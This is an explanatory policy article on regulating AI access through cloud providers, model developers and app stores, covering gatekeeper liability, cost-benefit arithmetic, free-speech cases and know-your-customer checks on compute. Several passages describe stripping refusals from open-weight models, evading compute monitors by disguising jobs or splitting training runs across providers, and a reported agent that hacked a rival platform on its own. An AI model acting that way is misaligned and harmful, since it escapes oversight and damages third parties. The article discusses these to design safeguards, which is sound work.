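# Regulating access to AI: the duties of cloud providers, model developers and distributors to prevent misuse

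## How a model reaches its users and who can cut it off

Access regulation aims to control powerful AI by placing legal duties on the companies people must go through to use it. These include cloud providers, which rent out computing power; model developers, which train AI models and usually also run them as a service; and distributors such as app stores, which carry the finished applications. Each is a chokepoint, a company that many users depend on and that can refuse or withdraw its service. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from criminals, or to take a model out of use, can then act through a few firms instead of pursuing every user. The first real use of such a power came in June 2026, when a US order took two models made by the developer Anthropic offline. What such an order can achieve depends on where a model runs and how much each company involved knows about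 the people using it.

### From chips to users

The kind of AI model behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train a model by having computers process a huge body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement (further training on a smaller data set) and deployment, when the model answers real requests. They expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of specialised chips. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy of the model without having paid to train it.

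An AI model reaches its end users through a chain of companies. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, sorts them by function: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, suppliers of training data, model developers, companies that build applications, and platforms, such as online marketplaces and social networks, through which AI outputs can have effects in the world. A few companies dominate chip production. By LawAI's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories need. Cloud computing is nearly as concentrated. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market, and almost every AI deployment relies on companies like these for computing, storage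 and network capacity, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

Further down the chain, there are many more organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents for business relationships around 36 large model providers and found links among about 9,700 organisations. The data leave out private deals, so the true number is higher. The paper describes the supply chain as a network rather than a line because one firm often holds several positions. OpenAI, for instance, does research, provides models to other businesses and runs its own chatbot.

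Developers offer a finished model in one of two main ways. A hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls. Other companies' software sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), and the customer never holds the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually through a model-hosting site. According to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article on concentration in the industry, a programmer who downloads a model can alter it and build on the altered version, while one who uses an API can only communicate with a model that someone else runs. The most advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

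### One request, step by step

Suppose a small company sells an app that drafts business letters using a hosted model from a large developer. The app company knows each user's account and payment details, can read their prompts, and knows what the app is for. It can close an account or refuse certain kinds of request.

The app then sends the prompt to the developer's API, together with a credential that identifies the app company as the paying customer. The developer's servers receive the full prompt and produce the full answer, and the developer can count how many requests each customer sends. But its customer is ordinarily the app company, so it may never learn who typed the prompt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update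 safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. If the developer revokes the app company's credential because of one abusive user, every other user of the app loses the service too.

The model runs on data-centre chips that the developer often rents from a cloud provider. The provider's customer is the developer, and the people using the app are two steps removed from the provider. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers already collect customers' names, addresses and payment data, records of the hardware each customer orders and for how many hours, and technical readings such as power consumption and network traffic. From these a provider can estimate how much computing a customer uses, and probably whether a large job is training a model or running one. Cloud services are ordinarily designed so that the provider cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A provider can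 easily shut an account or switch off some of its machines, but Heim and colleagues judged that, as of 2024, it could not single out a particular model without looking inside the customer's work.

The answer travels back the same way, which gives the developer and then the app company a last opportunity to block it.

| Step | Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user opens the app and types a request | App company | The user's account and payment details, the prompt, the app's purpose | This user, a feature, a type of request |
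| The app calls the API | Model developer | The app company's identity and payments, the prompt, the number of requests; often not the user's identity | One request, one business customer with all its users, a capability, the whole model |
| The model runs in a rented data centre | Cloud provider | The developer's identity and payments, hardware, hours of use, power and network load; not prompts, code or data | The developer's account or some of its machines; not a chosen user or model |
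| The answer returns | Model developer, then app company | The text of the answer | Delivery of that answer |

Chip makers do not appear in the table because they play no part in handling a request. They cannot see how a chip is used once they have sold it, and government restrictions on chip sales take time to have an effect. A cloud provider, as LawAI observes, can revoke access in real time, much as a bank can freeze an account.

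The company that can cut off the most users knows the least about each of them. A cloud provider could shut down a developer's entire service, yet it has no way to tell a customer writing letters from a fraudster. The app company is far better placed to make that distinction, but a user it bans may switch to a rival app built on the same model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division of knowledge when it considers who should be responsible for AI failures. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular market are often smaller and less technically capable, and users know their own purposes but may not know about faults that arose earlier. Even the full text of a prompt may not show whether a request is legitimate. LawAI gives the example of a detailed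 discussion of virology, which could serve vaccine research or a weapons project depending on who is asking.

One company can fill several of the roles in the table. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the app company and the developer, so it holds both the account details and the prompt. Google can fill all the roles, since it owns a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and offers them in its own app. Combining roles lets one company see much more, but it also removes any outside firm that might refuse service. Heim and colleagues want cloud duties to cover a company that supplies its own computing, so that it cannot avoid them by calling its use internal. A cloud provider that sells ready-made models through its own API belongs in the developer's row of the table for those customers, and it can see as much of their use as a developer can.

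### The same request to a downloaded model

To get the same letter from an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights from a model-hosting site and runs them with free software on a home computer. The prompt and the answer never leave that computer. No app company has an account to close, no cloud provider supplies the computing, and the developer receives no request to read, count or refuse. None of the powers on Toh and Jain's list works on that copy. The user can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals and pass the altered version to others without the developer finding out.

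The hosting site can only take the file down, which prevents further downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies already on other machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall or repair all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

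Some controls return if the user of an open-weight model lacks the hardware to run it. The larger models need more computing power than a home machine has, and a user who rents it is again dealing with a cloud provider. The provider learns who is paying and how much computing power the job uses, but not what the model is writing. Other companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API. They can monitor customers and refuse them service, as a developer can, but a customer they turn away can go to another host or download the weights.

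### What a law can regulate

Lawmakers can regulate the model, its use, the company that develops it, or access to it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the first three for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated individual models. It covered those whose training required more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such thresholds become outdated. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

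Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, targeted the use of AI. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Rules on use reach many more firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They would rather regulate the company that develops the AI and supervise its conduct as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

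Toh and Jain distinguish deciding how capable a system may become from deciding who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise separates government approvals for training a model, releasing its weights and opening an API. Only the last two concern access. A rule on access can also bind a company that has never trained a model. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, directed the government to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers.

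One law can mix the four, partly because legislators have to decide both whom the law covers and what they must do, and can base the two decisions on different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several properties that could determine coverage, including a developer's number of employees, the cost of computing and a model's performance on tests. A legislature could use any of these to select companies and then require those companies to verify their customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept a mixture, in which a property of the model triggers duties that extend to the developer's other activities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act already spreads duties along the chain, with separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. *From Turing to Tomorrow*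 (2025), a study of British policy, points out that regulators in many other fields routinely combine rules at several stages of a product's life.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is deliberate harmful use by a person, such as a criminal asking a model for help breaking into a company's network. A system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report treats malicious use as one category of risk and places possible loss of control under another, malfunctions.

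The second danger grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software instead of only returning text. Reed and colleagues explain that the user chooses the goal but the agent selects the means, which the user may neither want nor expect. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

Researchers often propose the same controls for people who misuse AI and for AI systems that go wrong on their own. Heim and colleagues, for example, suggest that cloud providers could cut off customers who lack a required licence and disable AI systems whose activity is "uncontrollable", such as one that spreads like a computer worm. Switching off a model stops it in either case. Other access controls work less well against faulty systems. Identity checks may deter or expose a fraudster, but they offer little protection when an honest customer's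 agent malfunctions, and closing that customer's account leaves the fault in place for everyone else. Rules on use have a similar gap because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that arose during training, and may themselves be its victims. Whoever can repair or withdraw the model has to deal with such faults, and for a hosted model that is normally the developer.

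## Why regulate the company that controls access

Laws that put duties on the developer or cloud provider, and not only on the user who misuses an AI system, rest on an older idea from the study of corporate crime called gatekeeper liability. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. In a standard example, a company that wants to deceive investors needs an accountant to approve its books, so penalising accountants who approve false books can stop the fraud even when the directors do not fear prosecution.

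### Kraakman's conditions

Many people could prevent crimes by refusing to deal with the criminals, and Kraakman did not propose to make all of them liable. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, traced how US law applied the idea to the internet and quoted the four conditions that Kraakman set:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
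- Gatekeepers have no private incentive to prevent it, or too weak a one.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, because a company that has to police its customers becomes harder for all of them to deal with.

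AI meets these conditions unevenly, because penalties on users deter some kinds of misuse but barely deter others. The police and the courts can usually reach an employee who makes a fake intimate image of a colleague, but not a fraudster working abroad under a false name, who also has no assets worth suing for. Zittrain describes the same difficulty with online copying. In 1997 Congress made it easier to prosecute individuals who shared copyrighted works without seeking a profit, but the law could not bring copying back to its earlier level without more money for enforcement. Punishment also comes too late for some harms. LawAI considers prevention more valuable where the damage is irreversible or happens very fast, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Kraakman's requirement therefore supports access duties more strongly for a limited set of grave harms than for misuse in general.

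Developers' private reasons to prevent misuse, such as avoiding bad publicity and keeping business customers, are not always enough. Developers commonly train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compared what providers prohibit in their terms with the safeguards they build, and found no safeguards for some prohibited uses. A developer that turns away a paying customer who would commit fraud loses revenue, while the victims of that fraud would mostly be strangers to the developer. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists this financial dependence on customers among the well-known flaws of gatekeeping by law firms, banks and accountants, and adds that gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

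Reliable prevention is the hardest requirement for AI gatekeepers to meet. Closed models account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to MIT and Georgia Tech research reported by Brookings, so duties on their developers would cover most AI use. They would cover a smaller share of misuse if criminals move to open models because nobody there can refuse them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also notes that no known technique prevents all misuse of any model, and that a closed model becomes easier to strip of its safeguards the more its provider lets customers customise it. Criminals could also bypass the gatekeeper by stealing the model's weights. *Regulating AI Agents* points to Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to protect both the model and its physical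 infrastructure.

How reliably a developer can prevent misuse by refusing access also changes over time. Until open-weight models catch up, the developer may be the only source of a new capability, and so nearly meets Kraakman's requirement. Once they catch up, its refusal prevents much less misuse.

A developer can scan prompts cheaply with software, but judging them is harder. Zittrain made a similar point about the operators of early online bulletin boards, who would have had to assess whether users' posts were true in order to screen out defamation. He recalls Kraakman's distinction between three roles: a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, and a chaperone watches and influences clients over a long relationship. A cloud provider, which cannot read its customers' work, is equipped to be a bouncer. A developer that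 can follow an account's requests for months could act as a chaperone, but this would cost more and intrude more on its customers.

### Harm prevented and lawful use lost

A duty to check customers does more good than harm if

**harm prevented > cost of checking + value of lawful use refused**

Each part depends on quantities that a legislator could try to estimate. Let *M* be the number of customers who intend misuse, *d* the share of them that the check stops, *s* the share of those stopped who then do the same damage by another route, and *h* the average harm each would cause. Let *N* be the number of customers checked, *c* the cost of one check, *f* the share of lawful customers wrongly refused and *v* the value that each of them loses. The condition becomes

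*M* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × *h* > *N* × *c* + (*N* − *M*) × *f* × *v*

A hypothetical developer has a million customers, 100 of whom plan frauds that would each cost victims $500,000. A check costing $5 per customer stops 60 of the 100 from using the developer's model. Half of those 60 give up and the other half switch to an open-weight model, so the check prevents 30 frauds, worth $15 million. Checking every customer costs $5 million. If the developer wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful customers and each loses $400 of value, that adds about $4 million. The total is about $9 million, less than the losses prevented, so a duty to check customers is still worthwhile.

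The same check prevents only $3 million of harm, a third of what it costs, if 90 percent of the people it stops can switch. In this example, it breaks even at 70 percent. A narrower duty can do better. Suppose the frauds all depend on one advanced capability that only 20,000 customers want, including all 100 fraudsters. The developer can then run a more thorough check on only those customers, at $50 each. Even if each wrongly refused customer now loses $4,000, the total cost is about $1.8 million.

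| Invented case | Customers checked | Fraudsters who switch after refusal | Harm prevented | Checking plus lawful use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked, few alternatives | 1,000,000 | 50% | $15 million | $9.0 million |
| Everyone checked, easy alternatives | 1,000,000 | 90% | $3 million | $9.0 million |
| One capability checked, easy alternatives | 20,000 | 90% | $3 million | $1.8 million |

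Real values are much harder to obtain, especially the share of misusers that a check catches and the share of lawful users it turns away. For a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, *h* could be so large that the result depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure. The calculations also leave out who pays. LawAI observes that developers initially pay for preventive rules and usually pass the cost on to consumers, whereas under rules that apply only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss and then have to seek compensation.

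Tuch sets a stricter test than whether benefits exceed costs. He sees gatekeeper liability as a supplement to the wrongdoers' own liability, and thinks lawmakers can justify it only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove this to policymakers who are wary of new liability. For AI, the alternatives would be better-funded police and prosecutors, or stronger defences for the likely victims.

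### Bank checks and takedown notices

Banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. Tuch calls these rules against money laundering "proven effective" but offers no figures. He was assessing a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to extend the reporting method to other gatekeepers, such as the investment banks that manage share sales. A gatekeeper would report any suspicion of wrongdoing by a client but would not have to do anything further to stop it. In return for reporting, it would gain immunity from later lawsuits as long as it acted in good faith.

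When suspicion alone is enough to require a report, a gatekeeper finds it harder to claim that it noticed nothing. Reporting also suits an industry in which each company holds part of the evidence, because a single regulator can combine reports from several firms. A cloud provider that notices an unusual pattern of computing and a developer that notices odd prompts might each have too little to act on, but a regulator with both reports could identify an offender. Tuch goes further, suggesting that gatekeepers working on the same transaction should share information with one another, since none of them may suspect anything until they do.

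The immunity is harder to design. Tuch argues that a gatekeeper with broad immunity could report its client and then stop investigating, while one with narrow immunity could have its report used as evidence that it had seen warning signs. AI companies would face the same problem if a law required them to report suspicious accounts but left unclear whether they could keep serving those accounts.

A bank that serves a money launderer risks a fine, but when it refuses an honest customer, the customer bears most of the harm. Banks therefore have reason to drop whole groups of customers who look risky, a practice known as de-risking. Banks and regulators collect counts of reports and closed accounts, but these do not show how well the system works overall because they do not measure how much laundering was prevented or how many honest people were turned away.

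The other precedent is notice-and-takedown, under which a site that hosts other people's material does not have to search it all but must act once someone reports an unlawful item. US copyright law has protected hosts on roughly these terms since 1998, and LawAI cites the recent TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms, once notified, to remove intimate images published without consent. This takes the host little effort because the complainant does the searching. It works best where harm continues for as long as the material stays up. But an AI model can cause harm through one private answer that the eventual victim never sees, so there may be nobody to complain until the harm is done.

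Takedown rules also give hosts a reason to remove too much, because deleting a doubtful item preserves their legal protection, while leaving it up may mean defending it in court. Zittrain cites a study by Assaf Hamdani arguing that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would make online gatekeepers too cautious. He also recounts two American defamation cases that show how a badly designed rule can discourage checking. In 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe because it saw CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookshop. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier responsibility, because Prodigy had tried to screen its users' posts. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision a year later. An AI law that held developers liable only for misuse they had noticed would repeat the error, since developers could avoid liability by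 not looking for misuse.

File-sharing provides some evidence of where takedown fails. The Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but according to Zittrain the decision had no practical effect on the distribution or use of that kind of software. The newest networks at the time connected users directly and often had no central service to shut down. He predicted that software developers would come under pressure to write programs that could be recalled or altered after installation. Regulators face much the same difficulty with open-weight models.

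### Uses, developers or access

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to concentrate on the people who cause harm. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), who works for the firm, compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but has no separate rules for making hammers. He also notes that American law did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet and email, but held people responsible for how they used them. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal with or without AI, so Perault would give prosecutors technical training rather than make developers comply with rules that only large companies can afford. The firm has a financial interest in this position because it invests in technology start-ups and gains when regulation costs them less.

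A duty to verify every customer could well harm small firms. The hammer analogy, however, fits downloaded models much better than hosted ones. A hammer maker has no part in what happens after the sale, whereas the developer of a hosted model runs it for every request and can refuse the next one. Perault's argument also assumes that prosecutors can find the offender, and Kraakman's case for gatekeepers starts from situations where they can't.

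Other supporters of use-based rules would give companies more duties. Stoica (2026), a computer scientist writing in *Fortune*, wants rules based on outcomes and continuous evaluation, because he cares more about what a system does in practice than what it might be capable of. An *IEEE Spectrum* article of February 2026 also proposes regulating uses, but with enforcement at app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers. That version needs gatekeepers as much as any access law does, but their duties would be triggered by a prohibited use rather than by the power of the model.

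Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use burden developers anyway, because businesses that would have to comply may decide not to adopt AI. They instead propose supervising the large developers as companies, as the US does in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change quickly. They count only five to ten US firms at the frontier. Selecting these firms by annual spending would avoid some questions about how to measure the computing used to train a model, such as whether to include failed attempts or the computing that produced synthetic training data. They also value regulation because it can help the public and the government learn about dangers that are still poorly understood.

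This proposal specifies which companies to supervise but deliberately leaves open what the supervisor should require of them, which may or may not include verifying users. Its spending threshold is a weakness for preventing misuse because it leaves out small companies with access to dangerous tools, such as those that charge customers to use open-weight models they did not train.

Supporters of access rules would attach duties to the service itself, whoever provides it. Heim and colleagues' proposals for cloud providers take this form, as does Toh and Jain's scheme for giving different users different capabilities. Such rules are attractive because a company can refuse access before any harm occurs and reverse a mistaken refusal, neither of which is possible with a fraud prosecution. Critics object to the power the rules give private firms. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies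 that regulators enlist to police other businesses, warns that poor design will create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

Companies that control access to AI models may also compete with the customers they screen. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to application developers while building or investing in applications of their own. They want a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A duty to refuse risky customers would work against that ban, because it would give a model developer a plausible excuse to cut off a rival. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the company to give reasons and letting the customer appeal to someone outside it, though each appeal would add to the cost of regulation.

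### Free speech in the United States

American law may also make it easier for governments to restrict access to a hosted model than to stop a developer from publishing its model's weights. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders forbidding publication in advance. If model weights count as speech, a ban on publishing them looks like a prior restraint. A rule requiring a company to identify its customers before serving them looks more like ordinary business regulation.

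The first relevant cases were about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that prevented him from publishing Snuffle, an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could decide. According to Lawfare, the opinion has no legal force but has influenced other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable text of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit also applied the amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against posting it online. The First Amendment therefore requires the government to justify restrictions on code, which it can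 sometimes do.

Courts have since divided over 3D-printed guns. New Jersey makes it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for 3D-printing firearms. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026), the court found that the company had not given enough detail about its code for judges to decide whether the Constitution protected it. The court accepted, in a passage quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026), that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but it wanted signs that these files expressed something.

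Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the disagreement as being about the order of the legal analysis. According to the petition, the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* first accepted that code is speech and considered what the code can do only when asking whether the restriction was justified, whereas the Third Circuit begins with what the code can do and may conclude that the First Amendment does not apply. Edwards reported on 25 September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026), that the Supreme Court had told New Jersey to answer the petition. This does not mean the Court will hear the case.

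None of these cases concerned model weights, which are a weaker candidate for protection than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A developer defending a release in the Third Circuit would have to explain what the file itself expresses, and even the reasoning in *Junger* depended on people exchanging ideas through code. Lawfare's analysis rejects a general right to distribute weights. A developer seeking protection could point out that a file of weights does nothing by itself, much as Defense Distributed says its gun files need further software, equipment and human judgment before they produce anything.

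Regulating hosted services can also raise First Amendment problems. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Barthold relies on the public's right to receive information and on a developer's right to editorial control, which he thinks covers the choice of training data and safeguards. If courts agree, a law that dictates which questions a model refuses would be more vulnerable than one that only requires identity checks. LawAI reports that federal courts have already blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because they could discourage parody and satire.

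Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that even a duty to publish information can lead to litigation. In a March 2026 ruling reproduced by Reason (2026), a judge refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data. The judge thought the developer that had sued might eventually win but had not yet shown that this was likely. Ball, quoted by Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and expects national security to make them difficult for those who want to protect the technology as speech.

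A government may win in court too late to stop a publication. Blackman (2020), a lawyer for Defense Distributed, recalls arguing four emergency motions over the company's gun files in five days. He won three and lost the fourth, when the court issued an injunction blocking the company's settlement with the federal government, but the files had already been online by then.

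## Cloud providers: checking who rents large amounts of computing power

A court order cannot contain a model once its files are public. Cloud providers can check customers earlier, while a developer is still renting the chips to train the model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and few organisations own that many. A provider can identify the customer and refuse to serve it, even though it cannot read the customer's code.

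### A know-your-customer scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud providers check their largest AI customers much as banks check theirs. Export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. No US law required providers to verify customers' identities before renting them large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim advised against banning all Chinese customers because those customers would then turn to suppliers outside US control.

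The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computing, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer at that level could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability.

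A company above the threshold would have to give its registered address, proof of incorporation, tax number, and the names of its directors and board. It would also have to give the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its senior staff and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would check all this against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any plan to sublet it. It would also report customers that matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs including appearing on a sanctions list, having funding of unclear origin, and requesting far more computing than current leading models need.

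Providers do not always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers count chip-hours continuously and issue warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model requires, and those who need that much usually have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first.

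### Four roles

Heim and colleagues proposed identity checks as part of a larger system in which cloud providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules.

Securing a model means protecting it from theft and sabotage. The provider protects the building, hardware and network, while the customer protects its own accounts and data. Heim and colleagues thought this protection sufficient against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, and wanted stricter standards for data centres that can train frontier models. Every other access control depends on this security, because anyone who steals a model's weights can bypass the rest.

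After an incident, investigators could use the billing records that providers already keep to find the customer responsible. Governments could also use anonymized totals from these records to track how fast AI computing is growing. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep the detailed records confidential unless investigators or a court needed them.

Verifying what customers say about their computing use takes more effort. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer with enough chips for such a run says it is training several smaller models instead. The provider would ask how the customer is dividing its computing, compare the answer with the meter readings and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Spot checks might be enough for low-risk customers.

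A provider can enforce a rule by withholding access to chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government, by slowing a suspicious job while someone investigates, or by closing the account. It can also act on violations that others find. Intelligence agencies, for example, might know something about a customer that usage data could not show.

### What a provider can learn without reading the work

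Identity is the easiest thing to ask customers for, but they can fake much of the information that providers routinely collect, such as billing addresses and the IP addresses they log in from. Since so few customers rent on this scale, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate them as thoroughly as banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

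A provider can start with a customer's order to judge whether the customer is training a model or running one. An order for tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network suggests training. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and little data passes to or from the internet. Running a model as a public service requires constantly exchanging data with users over the internet.

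The experimental evidence for such classification is encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite software that learned from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips and identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95 percent accuracy, but it did not have to distinguish training from running. In most such studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. A customer who wanted to hide the nature of its work could also alter it to mislead the software, though this would probably slow the work down.

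Even a 5 percent error rate could make most of the software's alerts false. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were frontier training runs, software that misjudged 5 percent of them would flag about 50 other jobs along with nine or ten frontier runs. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to collect a declaration from each customer, compare it with the software's result and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

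The amount of computing is simpler to establish:

**operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is well below 100 percent because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in training. At 40 percent utilisation, over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform

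10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. If each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time.

The number of chips required depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that around 60,000 H100s would be needed for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives only about 38,000, so their estimate implies a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14. A law that sets a threshold in operations would also have to specify how providers should calculate them.

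A provider can still rule out some training runs from the bill alone, without knowing utilisation. Even at full speed, 10,000 of these chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, too few for a run of 10^26. To estimate the actual number of operations more closely, the provider can use counters built into the chips, measure the data moving in and out of their memory, or track power consumption. The total will normally exceed the size of the final training run because it includes failed attempts and experiments. Egan and Heim think it could be two to four times as large.

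None of these measurements identifies the model, the training data or the safety tests the developer ran. Some recent chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that could certify one such fact to the provider while keeping everything else secret. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated this method in commercial use as of 2024.

### One job, four providers

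Banks in the US must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large sum into smaller transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run of 10^26 operations equally among four cloud providers, either using them all at once or moving the partly trained model from one to the next.

| Arrangement | What each provider sees | Operations at each provider | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
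|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 32,000 chips for 90 days | 10^26 | 100% |
| Four at the same time | 8,000 chips for 90 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Four in turn | 32,000 chips for 22.5 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |

A single provider running the whole job would issue Egan and Heim's warnings after 45 and 72 days. If the job is split among several providers, none of them reaches even the 50 percent warning. The smaller job of 10,000 chips would look even more ordinary, with each provider supplying 2,500 chips and reaching less than 8 percent of the threshold.

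Providers can detect a developer that moves from one provider to another by how fast it uses computing power. Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, and a developer using 32,000 chips would stand out from the first day. A developer that uses four providers at once is harder to spot from the number of chips, but the four parts of the training must stay synchronised. This requires constant traffic between the data centres, and providers already meter data entering and leaving. In 2024, splitting the training of a large model this way was impractical because all the chips still had to be in one place. New training methods that tolerate slow connections would remove that obstacle.

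The surest remedy is for providers to compare their customer lists, but competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked the US authorities to publish guidance on this. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would only detect a developer who used the same name, or named the same owner, at each provider.

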